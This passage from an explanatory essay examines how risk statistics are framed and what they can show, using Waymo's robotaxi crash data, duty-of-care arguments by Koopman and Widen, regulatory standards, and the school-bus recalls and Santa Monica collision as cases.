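The choice of exposure can change how people respond to an absolute number. In 1978, Paul Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that driving without a seatbelt carries a 0.00001 chance of a disabling injury on each trip, and told others that the chance is 0.33 over 50 years of driving. The two figures describe the same risk for someone who makes about 40,000 trips in those 50 years, but the people who saw the 50-year figure were more inclined to avoid the risk.

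The same is true of Waymo's figures. On a five-mile trip, the chance of a serious crash is so small that most people would ignore it, whether Waymo or a human is driving. Over 50 years at 12,000 miles a year, the chance is about 1 in 150 with Waymo and 1 in 8 with human drivers. The trip figure is useful for deciding how to get home tonight, and the 50-year figure for deciding whether to give up driving.

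### Relative and absolute risk in experiments

Researchers have tested these formats on ordinary readers for decades, mostly with medical examples. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011) pooled 35 studies containing 83 comparisons. Its example is a drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. That is a relative reduction of 50% and an absolute reduction of 5 percentage points. Doctors would say the number needed to treat is 20, because 20 people have to take the drug for one of them to avoid a fracture.

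People who saw the relative reduction thought the benefit was larger than people who saw the absolute one did, by 0.41 standard deviations, and found it more persuasive, by 0.66. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the relative version was more persuaded than about 75% of those who read the absolute version. But the two groups understood the benefit almost equally well (a difference of 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to 0.43).

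The literature conflicts on whether relative risks reduce understanding. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, says that they tend to reduce it and to make the risk seem larger. Cochrane's interval for understanding is wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction, so the claim about understanding is much less certain than the claim about persuasion. None of the 35 studies measured what people went on to do.

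A newer and larger review, the Making Numbers Meaningful project, supports the finding on persuasion. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) collected 17 findings on whether a relative reduction makes people more willing to act than a pair of absolute risks or the difference between them. Fourteen showed that it does, and three showed no significant effect. In one of the 14, a 1993 study by Malenka and colleagues, 57% of patients chose a medicine when its benefit was described in relative terms and 15% when it was described in absolute terms.

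Malenka and colleagues also gave people the baseline risk together with the relative change, and only 28% could identify the absolute benefit. Publishing "95% fewer" along with the human crash rate would likewise give readers everything they need to calculate the absolute risk, but most of them probably wouldn't get it right.

*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test that Spiegelhalter and three colleagues ran on the BBC News website. In March 2019, they and the BBC prepared two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version said that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chances of the condition by 50%. The other said that about 9 in 100 people who ate that much had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one portion. A link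 at the end led to a survey, and the analysis used answers from 1,093 people.

Of the people who read the relative version, 189 had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median answers, 17 and 9 in 100, were close to the truth, but about 97% of individuals were wrong. The median error on the higher risk was 11 in 100, and 30 people gave figures implying that mushrooms increased the risk. People who read the absolute version and had to recall the numbers had a median error of zero.

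This comparison is somewhat unfair to the relative version, because remembering a number is easier than guessing one. The variation in guesses is more useful: readers of the same story gave widely different answers, even though more than 80% of the sample had a degree. Farmer and colleagues think the median guess was good because individual errors cancelled out, and warn that this might not happen with a rarer risk of, say, 1 in 10,000. A rider's yearly chance of a serious crash in a Waymo is about that size, and few people have any experience on which to base a guess.

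The BBC readers rated the absolute and relative versions equally interesting and, overall, equally easy to understand, although editors sometimes worry that absolute numbers make a story dull or hard to follow. But readers of the relative version rated it less clear if they first had to estimate the absolute risks, presumably because they hadn't noticed until then that this information was missing.

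### Counts, percentages and "1 in X"

Gigerenzer recommends natural frequencies, such as 3 in 1,000. According to *Communicating with Patients about Harms and Risks*, his reason is that humans and animals encountered risks as counts of cases for most of their evolution. Cochrane found that people understood natural frequencies 0.69 standard deviations better than percentages, but only in studies of diagnostic and screening tests.

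Tests are a special case because their results are much easier to interpret from counts than from percentages. Suppose a monitor checks a chatbot's conversations for attempts to build a weapon. If 0.1% of conversations are dangerous, and the monitor flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones, few people can work out how likely a flagged conversation is to be dangerous. In counts, 10 of every 10,000 conversations are dangerous, and the monitor flags 9 of them and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. So 9 of the about 109 flagged conversations are dangerous, or about 8%.

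The counts help because they all come from the same 10,000 conversations, so they already reflect how rare the dangerous ones are. Mentioning a group is not enough to help readers in this way. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reports that people did no better with "a percentage of a sample" than with the chance of a single event. For this reason, the Making Numbers Meaningful reviewers reserve the term "natural frequency" for linked counts like those in the monitor example, and say this clears up some apparent contradictions in the research.

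Stating a single risk as 0.3% or as 3 in 1,000 seems to make little difference to how large people think it is. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found five reasonably credible comparisons of this effect, and none showed a significant difference.

The evidence is mixed on which format helps people compare two risks. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study by Woloshin and Schwartz in which people answered questions about differences better with percentages. But it also finds strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily with counts per 100 or 1,000.

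Large counts can also mislead. In 1997, Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people judged a cancer that "kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people" to be more dangerous than one that "kills 24.14 out of 100", although the second is almost twice as deadly. They seem to have focused on the 1,286 and given too little weight to the 10,000, a mistake called denominator neglect.

Later studies have not reproduced this reliably. Ancker and colleagues list four findings that changing the denominator did not affect how likely an event seemed, and one that it did. In another study, larger denominators increased worry about two rare side effects but not about two more common ones. The evidence on pictures is more consistent. People think a risk is larger when a chart shows only the people affected than when it also shows everyone else. "841 fewer injury crashes", without the mileage, is the verbal equivalent of a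 chart that shows only the people affected, though nobody seems to have tested whether it has the same effect.

The "1 in X" format is best avoided. Ancker and colleagues found 16 results in which it made a risk seem larger or more worrying than another format did, and 6 in which it made no difference. It also makes comparisons awkward because X, like miles between crashes, is the reciprocal of a rate, so a larger X means a smaller risk. The yearly risks with Waymo and with human drivers are therefore better compared as 1 in 10,000 and 26 in 10,000 than as 1 in 7,500 and 1 in 390. The first pair also includes a "1 in" figure, but both figures have the same denominator.

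The wording of absolute numbers also affects how people judge a risk. Benda and colleagues report that people worry less about a side effect when they read that a drug affects 3 more people in 100, on top of the 10 who would have had the problem anyway, than when they read "13 in 100" with the drug and "10 in 100" without it. A developer could therefore play down a risk using only absolute numbers. The case for them is that they let readers check the size of the risk, which a relative reduction alone does not.

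### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Organisations often leave out the uncertainty because they fear that people will trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. They gave people figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of their uncertainty. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only a little. Most of the fall in trust came from statements in words, such as that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced it little.

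Some kinds of uncertainty reduce trust more than others. In 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed more than 2,000 Americans a graphic on how well eye protection prevented the spread of Covid-19. Those who read that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less (by about a quarter of a standard deviation) and thought eye protection less effective (by about a fifth) than those who read nothing about quality. People ought to put less trust in weak evidence, so this is hardly a reason to withhold its quality. But it gives a developer a motive to publish a confidence interval, which reduces trust by almost nothing, and to keep quiet about doubts over the data behind it.

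A range can also make a risk seem larger. Ancker and colleagues found 12 comparisons between a single number and a number with its uncertainty. In five, showing the uncertainty made people perceive more risk or worry more about it, and in the other seven it made no difference. Little is known about the case closest to Waymo's, which is a reduction published with its confidence interval. Benda and colleagues found no study on how uncertainty about the difference between two risks affects readers, and too little evidence to say how any format for presenting such differences affects trust.

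### How much three crashes can show

Waymo's headline figure of 95% fewer serious crashes rests on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Estimating the uncertainty from the square root of the count works well for large numbers, but a count this small needs a more exact method. The square root of 3 is about 1.7, and the usual margin of twice that gives a range from −0.5 to 6.5, which includes impossible values because the number of crashes can't be negative.

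Suppose serious crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, and let λ be the number to expect over the distance driven. The chance of seeing exactly *k* crashes is then

e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

This is the Poisson distribution, which Waymo also uses for its rates. The 95% confidence interval contains every λ that could reasonably have produced 3 crashes. At its lower end, a fleet would have 3 or more crashes only 2.5% of the time:

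1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 0.62.

At its upper end, a fleet would have 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025, which gives λ ≈ 8.77.

The table compares these limits with the human benchmark, treating the 58 as exact.

| | Lower limit | Best estimate | Upper limit | Human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious crashes in 271.3 million miles | 0.6 | 3 | 8.8 | 58 |
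| Reduction | 99% | 95% | 85% | |
| Per 10,000 people travelling 12,000 miles a year | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 26 |

"Between 85% and 99% fewer" sounds fairly precise even though the upper limit for Waymo's own crash rate is 14 times the lower one. This is because the human rate is so large that even a big error in Waymo's rate is a small percentage of it. We can therefore be confident that Waymo does much better than human drivers, but we can't yet give a good estimate of how many serious crashes to expect from a fleet ten times the size.

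Three crashes are enough to show a difference when 58 were expected, although people sometimes object that so few can't prove anything. A big enough difference can be detected from very few events. Waymo explains this with a school test that 30% of pupils fail. In a class of 20, about 6 should fail. If 10 do, the class might just have been unlucky, but if only 1 does, the class is significantly better than average, even though 1 is a smaller count than 10.

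The more serious limitation is that the interval accounts only for chance, not for error in the human benchmark. Even if the true benchmark were 29 serious crashes instead of 58, Waymo's reduction would still be about 90%, with an interval from 70% to 98%.

Waymo had about 183 crashes with injuries of any severity, against about 1,024 for human drivers. By the same method, the interval for the reduction is narrow, from about 79% to 85%. But the interval leaves out the largest source of doubt, which is the 32% correction for crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the reduction is 74%, which is outside the interval.

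### The rule of three

A developer who has seen no failures at all still can't say that the risk is zero. If each trial has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

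For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A chatbot that passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure could still fail up to about 3 times in 1,000. If it received a million similar requests a day, it could fail up to about 3,000 times daily. These figures assume that the tests resemble real requests, which is often doubtful.

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for three of its areas. The rule of three shows how different those results are.

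| Area | Driverless miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Upper bound for Waymo per million miles | Waymo at its upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.045 | about 70% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 | about 16% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 | about 58% more |

"100% fewer" is strong evidence of a large reduction in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta it is compatible with a fleet that has a higher rate of serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's results elsewhere make that unlikely, but a reader who saw only the three identical percentages would have no reason to trust one more than another.

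### How many miles it takes to say something about deaths

The best-known use of this rule in the debate about driverless cars is *Driving to Safety*, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock published at RAND in 2016. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. For a fleet with no deaths to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below that level, it must drive

3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

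Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that nobody could prove a driverless car safe by test driving alone before putting it on sale. Waymo's fleet, at more than 4 million miles a week, covers that distance in under 16 months.

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require a count of about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of *k* is about 1.96 ÷ √*k* as a fraction of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to about 8.8 billion miles, or 42 years of driving at 4 million miles a week.

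These thresholds depend on choices that are easy to miss, such as the confidence level and what is counted. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) cites a calculation that requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash. It uses 99% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 4.6. At 95% confidence, it would require only 195 million miles. The calculation also counts vehicles in fatal crashes, one for every 65 million miles, whereas Kalra and Paddock count deaths, one for every 92 million.

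Waymo's fleet has driven 271.3 million driverless miles, nearly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the company says it can't show a statistically significant result for deaths. The two are consistent because the 275 million applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as one category, so its headline figure doesn't show whether anyone died in its roughly 3 serious crashes.

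A rough calculation shows how close Waymo is to demonstrating a lower rate of fatal crashes. At the human rate in the insurers' institute study, people would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. With 6 expected, one or none would happen by chance only 1.7% of the time, and two or fewer 6.2% of the time, so Waymo could have at most one and still meet the usual standard of significance. Now suppose that Waymo's cars are actually 80% less likely to be in a fatal crash. The expected number would then be 1.2, but the cars would still have two or more, and so fail the test, about a third of the time. Researchers usually accept a chance of failure no higher than one in five.

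Waymo says it runs such calculations, called power analyses, before reporting on a new outcome. By these rough figures, it would need about 330 million miles, and it should have passed that total in about October if it kept driving 4 million miles a week. If its benchmark for deaths is similar, Waymo should soon be able to publish a separate figure for deaths, and regulators could reasonably ask for one.

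### Why absolute numbers also need a comparison

Defenders of comparisons reply that an absolute number can be meaningless to someone who has nothing to compare it with. Few people know whether 1.3 serious crashes a year per 10,000 travellers is good or terrible. Absolute numbers can also alarm people. Farmer and colleagues, who favour absolute numbers, concede that "unemployment rises by 18 000" may sound more dramatic than "unemployment rises by 0.1%", and that the percentage may be more informative.

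When a chatbot has a billion weekly users, the same risk can sound negligible as a rate but scandalous as a count. If the chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each week, it harms 1,000 people a week. A regulator needs both figures, because the rate describes the risk to an individual user and the count describes the total harm the regulator is responsible for limiting.

Exact numbers also don't always reassure people. In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, researchers showed Australians medicine leaflets with numerical risks of side effects, and the numbers worried some of them and made some distrustful. They wanted to know their own risk, not the average for a population. But they also wanted to know the exposure, meaning how many people had been in the tests, and many preferred counts because they thought counts showed this.

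Medical researchers have another reason to keep relative figures. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* explains that they are generally more stable when the baseline risk changes, so they carry over better to new places. This doesn't hold in Waymo's data. Its rate of injury crashes varies from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, a factor of about 1.7. As a share of the human benchmark, the rate varies from 10% in San Francisco to 35% in Los Angeles, a factor of 3.5. Some of that variation comes from how Waymo constructs the benchmarks. But on this evidence, someone predicting Waymo's crashes in a new city would do better to start from its absolute rate than from "82% fewer".

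The reply succeeds against a single absolute number with no comparison, but not against a pair of numbers. "About 1 in 10,000 travellers a year, probably between 0.3 and 4, compared with 26 for human drivers" gives the comparison, the size of the risk and the uncertainty. The guidance on reporting trials likewise recommends publishing both relative and absolute effects, because relative effects alone can exaggerate a benefit when the outcome is rare, as serious crashes are. Even in medicine, though, *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* notes that only 8% to 20% of trials follow this recommendation.

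Comparing an AI system's failure rate with a human one isn't always possible, though, because many AI systems do a job that no person did before. A robotaxi has an obvious comparison in a human driver, but there is no agreed human failure rate for a chatbot that talks to millions of people at once. The developer of such a system can still publish the number of failures, the exposure and the uncertainty interval, but someone then has to decide how many failures are too many without a human benchmark.

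## The case for judging against a duty of care

Even where a human benchmark exists, some critics think that beating it is not enough. The best known are Philip Koopman, the engineer who criticised Tesla's figures, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they agree that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but call this "necessary but insufficient". They argue that the cars should also avoid driving in ways that would be negligent in a person, and should not make the roads more dangerous for vulnerable groups such as children and road workers.

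They base their approach on how courts treat drivers. A driver is negligent if they take less care than a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances, and a court decides this from the facts of the case. Forty years of perfect driving don't excuse someone who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. They add that saving 1,000 lives doesn't excuse a homicide either.

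In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose that courts treat the software as a "computer driver". The software would be negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would have, and the manufacturer would be responsible. Koopman argued in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that this suits everyday crashes better than product liability does, because an injured person would only have to show how the car drove, not what was wrong with its software.

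An attentive, unimpaired driver is a higher standard than the average driver, but even careful drivers have some crashes, so a duty of care doesn't require zero risk. US judges sometimes explain it as a comparison of costs, following a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. People must take a precaution if its burden *B* is smaller than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

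Suppose that waiting for a stopped school bus delays a robotaxi passenger by 30 seconds, worth about 20 cents, and that driving past it has a one in a million chance of killing a child. If a life is worth $13 million, roughly the value that US transport officials use, the expected loss is $13, or 65 times the cost of waiting. Nobody has to do this calculation while driving, because the law already requires drivers to stop. In the US, courts usually treat a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse as automatically negligent.

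### What a good average can hide

Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths but kill only children getting on or off school buses. They admit that this is too specific to be likely. The milder example below, also invented, shows the injuries in a city in one year if people do all the driving, if robotaxis do it, and if the robotaxis also slow down near schools.

| People injured | Human drivers | Robotaxis | Robotaxis that slow down near schools |
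| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car occupants | 800 | 320 | 325 |
| Adults on foot or bicycles | 150 | 90 | 90 |
| Children near schools | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 445 |

The robotaxis halve the total number of injuries, but they injure 80% more children. The totals in the first two columns are enough to conclude that the robotaxis are better than human drivers, but a duty of care also requires a comparison with the last column. Slowing down would spare 60 children a year and injure five more occupants, for example in rear-end collisions. The 500 injuries that the robotaxis prevent do not justify 60 that the company could easily avoid.

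The case is harder if nobody knows how to build the cars in the last column. Banning the robotaxis would then spare 40 children and injure 540 other people. Koopman and Widen want companies to minimise such transfers of risk, even if total safety is somewhat lower as a result. They also cite a 2020 report for the European Commission that goes further and says no category of road user should face a higher risk. That seems too strict as an absolute rule when following it would lead to 540 injuries.

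A rule against transferring risk works only if regulators name the groups before they see the results. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for everybody, and researchers check 20 separate groups at the usual 95% confidence level, they will find at least one group for which the fleet looks significantly worse about 40% of the time (1 − 0.975²⁰). Waymo's published figures show no transfer of risk to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, all of whom have far fewer injury crashes with its cars than with human drivers. Its safety page has no separate figures for children or road workers.

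Averages can hide a harmful feature as well as a badly affected group. Koopman and Widen describe a car with automatic emergency braking that prevents many crashes and a self-driving feature that causes some. The car could still be safer than the average vehicle, although it would be safer still with the self-driving feature switched off. They call this a "risk subsidy", because one feature's safety benefit offsets another feature's harm.

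### Absence of unreasonable risk and the safety case

Vehicle regulators already look at specific dangers as well as totals. In the US and the EU, the usual standard is absence of unreasonable risk, under which the remaining risk must be acceptable. ISO 26262, an international standard for car electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk that people would judge unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The main UK safety standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

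Under US law, one dangerous behaviour can be a safety defect however good the car's overall record is. In late November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice on the same day (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall was for entering closed freeway lanes and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police gave hand signals, and neither depended on whether Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human drivers do.

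A safety case is the developer's argument that no unreasonable risk remains. It starts from a broad claim, such as that a car can safely carry passengers around Austin with nobody driving. The developer divides this into smaller claims, for example that the car detects school buses, stops for them and stays stopped until their lights go off. Each smaller claim needs evidence from simulation, test tracks or public roads, and an explanation of why that evidence is good enough. A critic can then challenge a particular step, which they can't do with a single crash rate.

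Waymo says that its crash comparison doesn't establish that its cars are "safe enough". The safety case has to establish that before each software release by showing absence of unreasonable risk, and Waymo then uses the crash data to check whether the process worked. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it uses twelve acceptance criteria to decide whether the cars are ready for changes such as a safety-relevant update or a new area.

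This is a better way to decide than waiting for crashes, but the company that wants to release the software also decides whether the argument is convincing. Waymo's August 2025 release presumably met those criteria, but it contained the fault that led the company's cars to drive past school buses.

### How the law defines an acceptable risk

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable for each hazard as well as for the whole system, so a provider can't rely on a good overall figure alone. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. They must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define in advance. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems. Driverless cars fall mainly under separate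 EU vehicle rules.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a duty of care with a test of average safety. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

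UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that steer and brake automatically on motorways. It requires them to be free of unreasonable risk and to cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general. The draft would require a safety case.

None of these phrases specifies how many failures are too many. Bernhard Nessler, Thomas Doms and Sepp Hochreiter criticized this vagueness in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), a paper about a draft of the EU AI Act. They warn that approving systems without proper statistical tests creates a false impression of trust. They propose defining the exact conditions in which a system will operate, setting a minimum performance that reflects the risk, and testing the system on independent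 random samples from those conditions.

The final Act's "probabilistic thresholds" partly achieve this, but Article 9 lets the provider choose them. A provider could set a threshold that its system already meets, and a regulator would have to argue that the threshold was too lenient without a number in the law to cite.

Regulators can define a duty of care more precisely than this. Guidance attached to Regulation 157 includes a model of a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to notice that another car is cutting in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. If the model driver would have avoided the collision, the automated car should too. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 EU regulation suggests, but does not require, a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is one death per 250 million miles, a little over a third of the rate Kalra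 and Paddock used for American drivers (one per 92 million miles).

The kind of test that Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter want would suit encounters with school buses. If a regulator allowed at most one illegal pass in 1,000 encounters, a company could show with 95% confidence that it met the limit by recording 3,000 randomly chosen encounters without an illegal pass (the rule of three). The method works much less well for deaths because they are too rare.

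### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator that December. Its cars are designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. As a result, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove past.

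Koopman and Widen had warned about faults like this in their 2024 paper. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but every car in a fleet uses the same software, so one bad update can give thousands of cars the same fault at once.

Waymo dates the first known incident to September 22. Its engineers found the cause in October, and by November 17 all 3,067 affected vehicles had new software. The cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between September 25 and November 14. The fault caused no collisions, so it did not affect Waymo's crash figures.

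The Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes in the first few months of the school year. In one of them, according to The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. Five came after Waymo assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses, and on November 24 NHTSA asked whether it had done so. Waymo announced the recall on December 5 but declined to suspend service because it believed its fix was good enough, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

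It's hard to say whether the cars did worse than human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. But the recall report gives neither that rate nor the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, which is needed to calculate Waymo's own rate.

The answer also depends on whether the fleet is treated as one driver or thousands. A person with 12 citations for passing school buses in seven weeks would probably lose their licence, so Waymo looks reckless when compared with a single driver. But its cars drove about 14 million miles in those weeks, which would take an average American motorist nearly 1,200 years. That is about one citation per century of driving, which may look ordinary next to the average motorist's record, although most illegal passes, by people or robotaxis, probably don't lead to a citation.

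The single driver is the better comparison when deciding whether to fix the fault, because one software change can correct every car, while no regulator can correct a thousand careless people so easily. Waymo seems to have accepted this when it recalled the software without claiming that human drivers were worse.

The recall didn't end the problem. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate companies, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still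 out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

The Waymo car did no worse than the five people around it, but it still broke a law that a careful driver would have obeyed. The software had detected that the car might need to wait, and the person helping it made the mistake. A duty of care covers the whole service, including remote staff, so Waymo can't treat the matter as closed just because it has replaced one piece of code.

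In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Opening the inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. If the incidents did stop in March, the later changes may have worked where the first fix didn't.

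### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child. According to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14, Insurance Journal reported in *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). Waymo calls this hypothetical driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so on these figures the Waymo hit her with less than a fifth of the energy that the human driver would have.

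NIEON sounds much like the driver whom Koopman and Widen want courts to imagine. But Waymo put the modelled driver in the same situation, at the same 17 miles an hour, and asked only how quickly that driver would have braked. NHTSA's investigation is broader. It will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

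Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* makes the same distinction. An average driver who brakes well has done what most people expect, but a bus or taxi driver should have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Waymo runs a taxi service, so it should meet the taxi driver's standard.

By a rough calculation, the Waymo would have stopped before it reached the girl if it had been going 15 miles an hour instead of 17 and had braked just as hard from the same spot. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. For the Waymo, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is enough to stop a car going 15.9 miles an hour. For the modelled human, it was 17² − 14² = 93, so a person driving at 10 miles an hour would have hit her at no more than about 2.6 miles an hour (the square root of 10² − 93). That person might not have hit her at all, because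 a slower car also travels less far before its driver reacts.

So Waymo can be right that its car reacted better than a person would have, even if a cautious person with slower reactions might have done the girl less harm. Whether a careful driver would have been going that slowly is a matter of judgement. The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 miles an hour, but a 15-mile-an-hour school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At 17 miles an hour, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds.

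Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) concludes that the Waymo was probably speeding moments before the crash. This is plausible but unproven, because the car had just turned left from a stop sign and may have stayed below 15 mph until it left the school zone. The NTSB gives no speed for that stretch, and in March it had not yet determined a cause.

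By the end of June, Waymo's cars had been in 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the 7. This overall record is a strong reason to keep the cars on the road, but it helps little in deciding how fast they should drive past a school. Waymo could lower that speed without giving up any of its advantage elsewhere.

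### What a strict standard could cost

The main danger of judging by individual failures is that officials may react to a shocking one by stopping a service that prevents many more. By Waymo's figures, its cars have had 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. The fleet drives four million miles a week, so suspending it would cause about 12 extra injury crashes a week if people drove those miles instead. Those injuries would get less public attention than a shocking failure, because nobody could tell which crashes the suspension had caused.

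Koopman and Widen are familiar with this argument, usually phrased as "the perfect should not be the enemy of the good." They answer that people won't forgive a pattern of harm that the company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. This predicts how the public would react more than it proves the public would be right. The better answer is that regulators rarely have to choose between accepting a fault and banning the fleet. For example, Waymo installed its first school-bus fix in 12 days while its cars kept driving.

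Smaller restrictions can also lead to injuries. About 8% of Waymo's driverless miles have been in Austin. If the cars there had stopped for three hours every school day in late 2025, when the whole fleet was driving two million miles a week, people would have had to drive about 14,000 extra miles a week. Given the difference between the injury crash rates of human drivers and Waymo in Austin, that would mean roughly one additional injury crash every six months. The district was recording about 40 illegal passes every six months, so the pause would have reduced injuries only if more than one in 40 of those passes would otherwise have hurt someone.

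Nobody knows whether the risk was that high. With no collisions in 19 passes, the risk per pass could be anything up to about one in six, by the rule of three. Waymo's refusal to stop was therefore defensible if all injuries count equally, but harder to defend if running over a child counts for more than a typical injury crash, which is often minor. Waymo had the numbers that would settle the question, such as how often its cars met a stopped bus and how close the children were, but the district had to decide what to ask for without them.

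Judging individual cases is also prone to hindsight bias. Once a car has hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV, almost any speed looks too fast, and an investigator can always imagine a driver careful enough to have avoided the collision. Regulators can reduce this bias by setting a standard of behaviour beforehand, such as a maximum speed past a school at drop-off time, and applying it whether or not anyone gets hurt.

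## The case for reasoned verdicts in words

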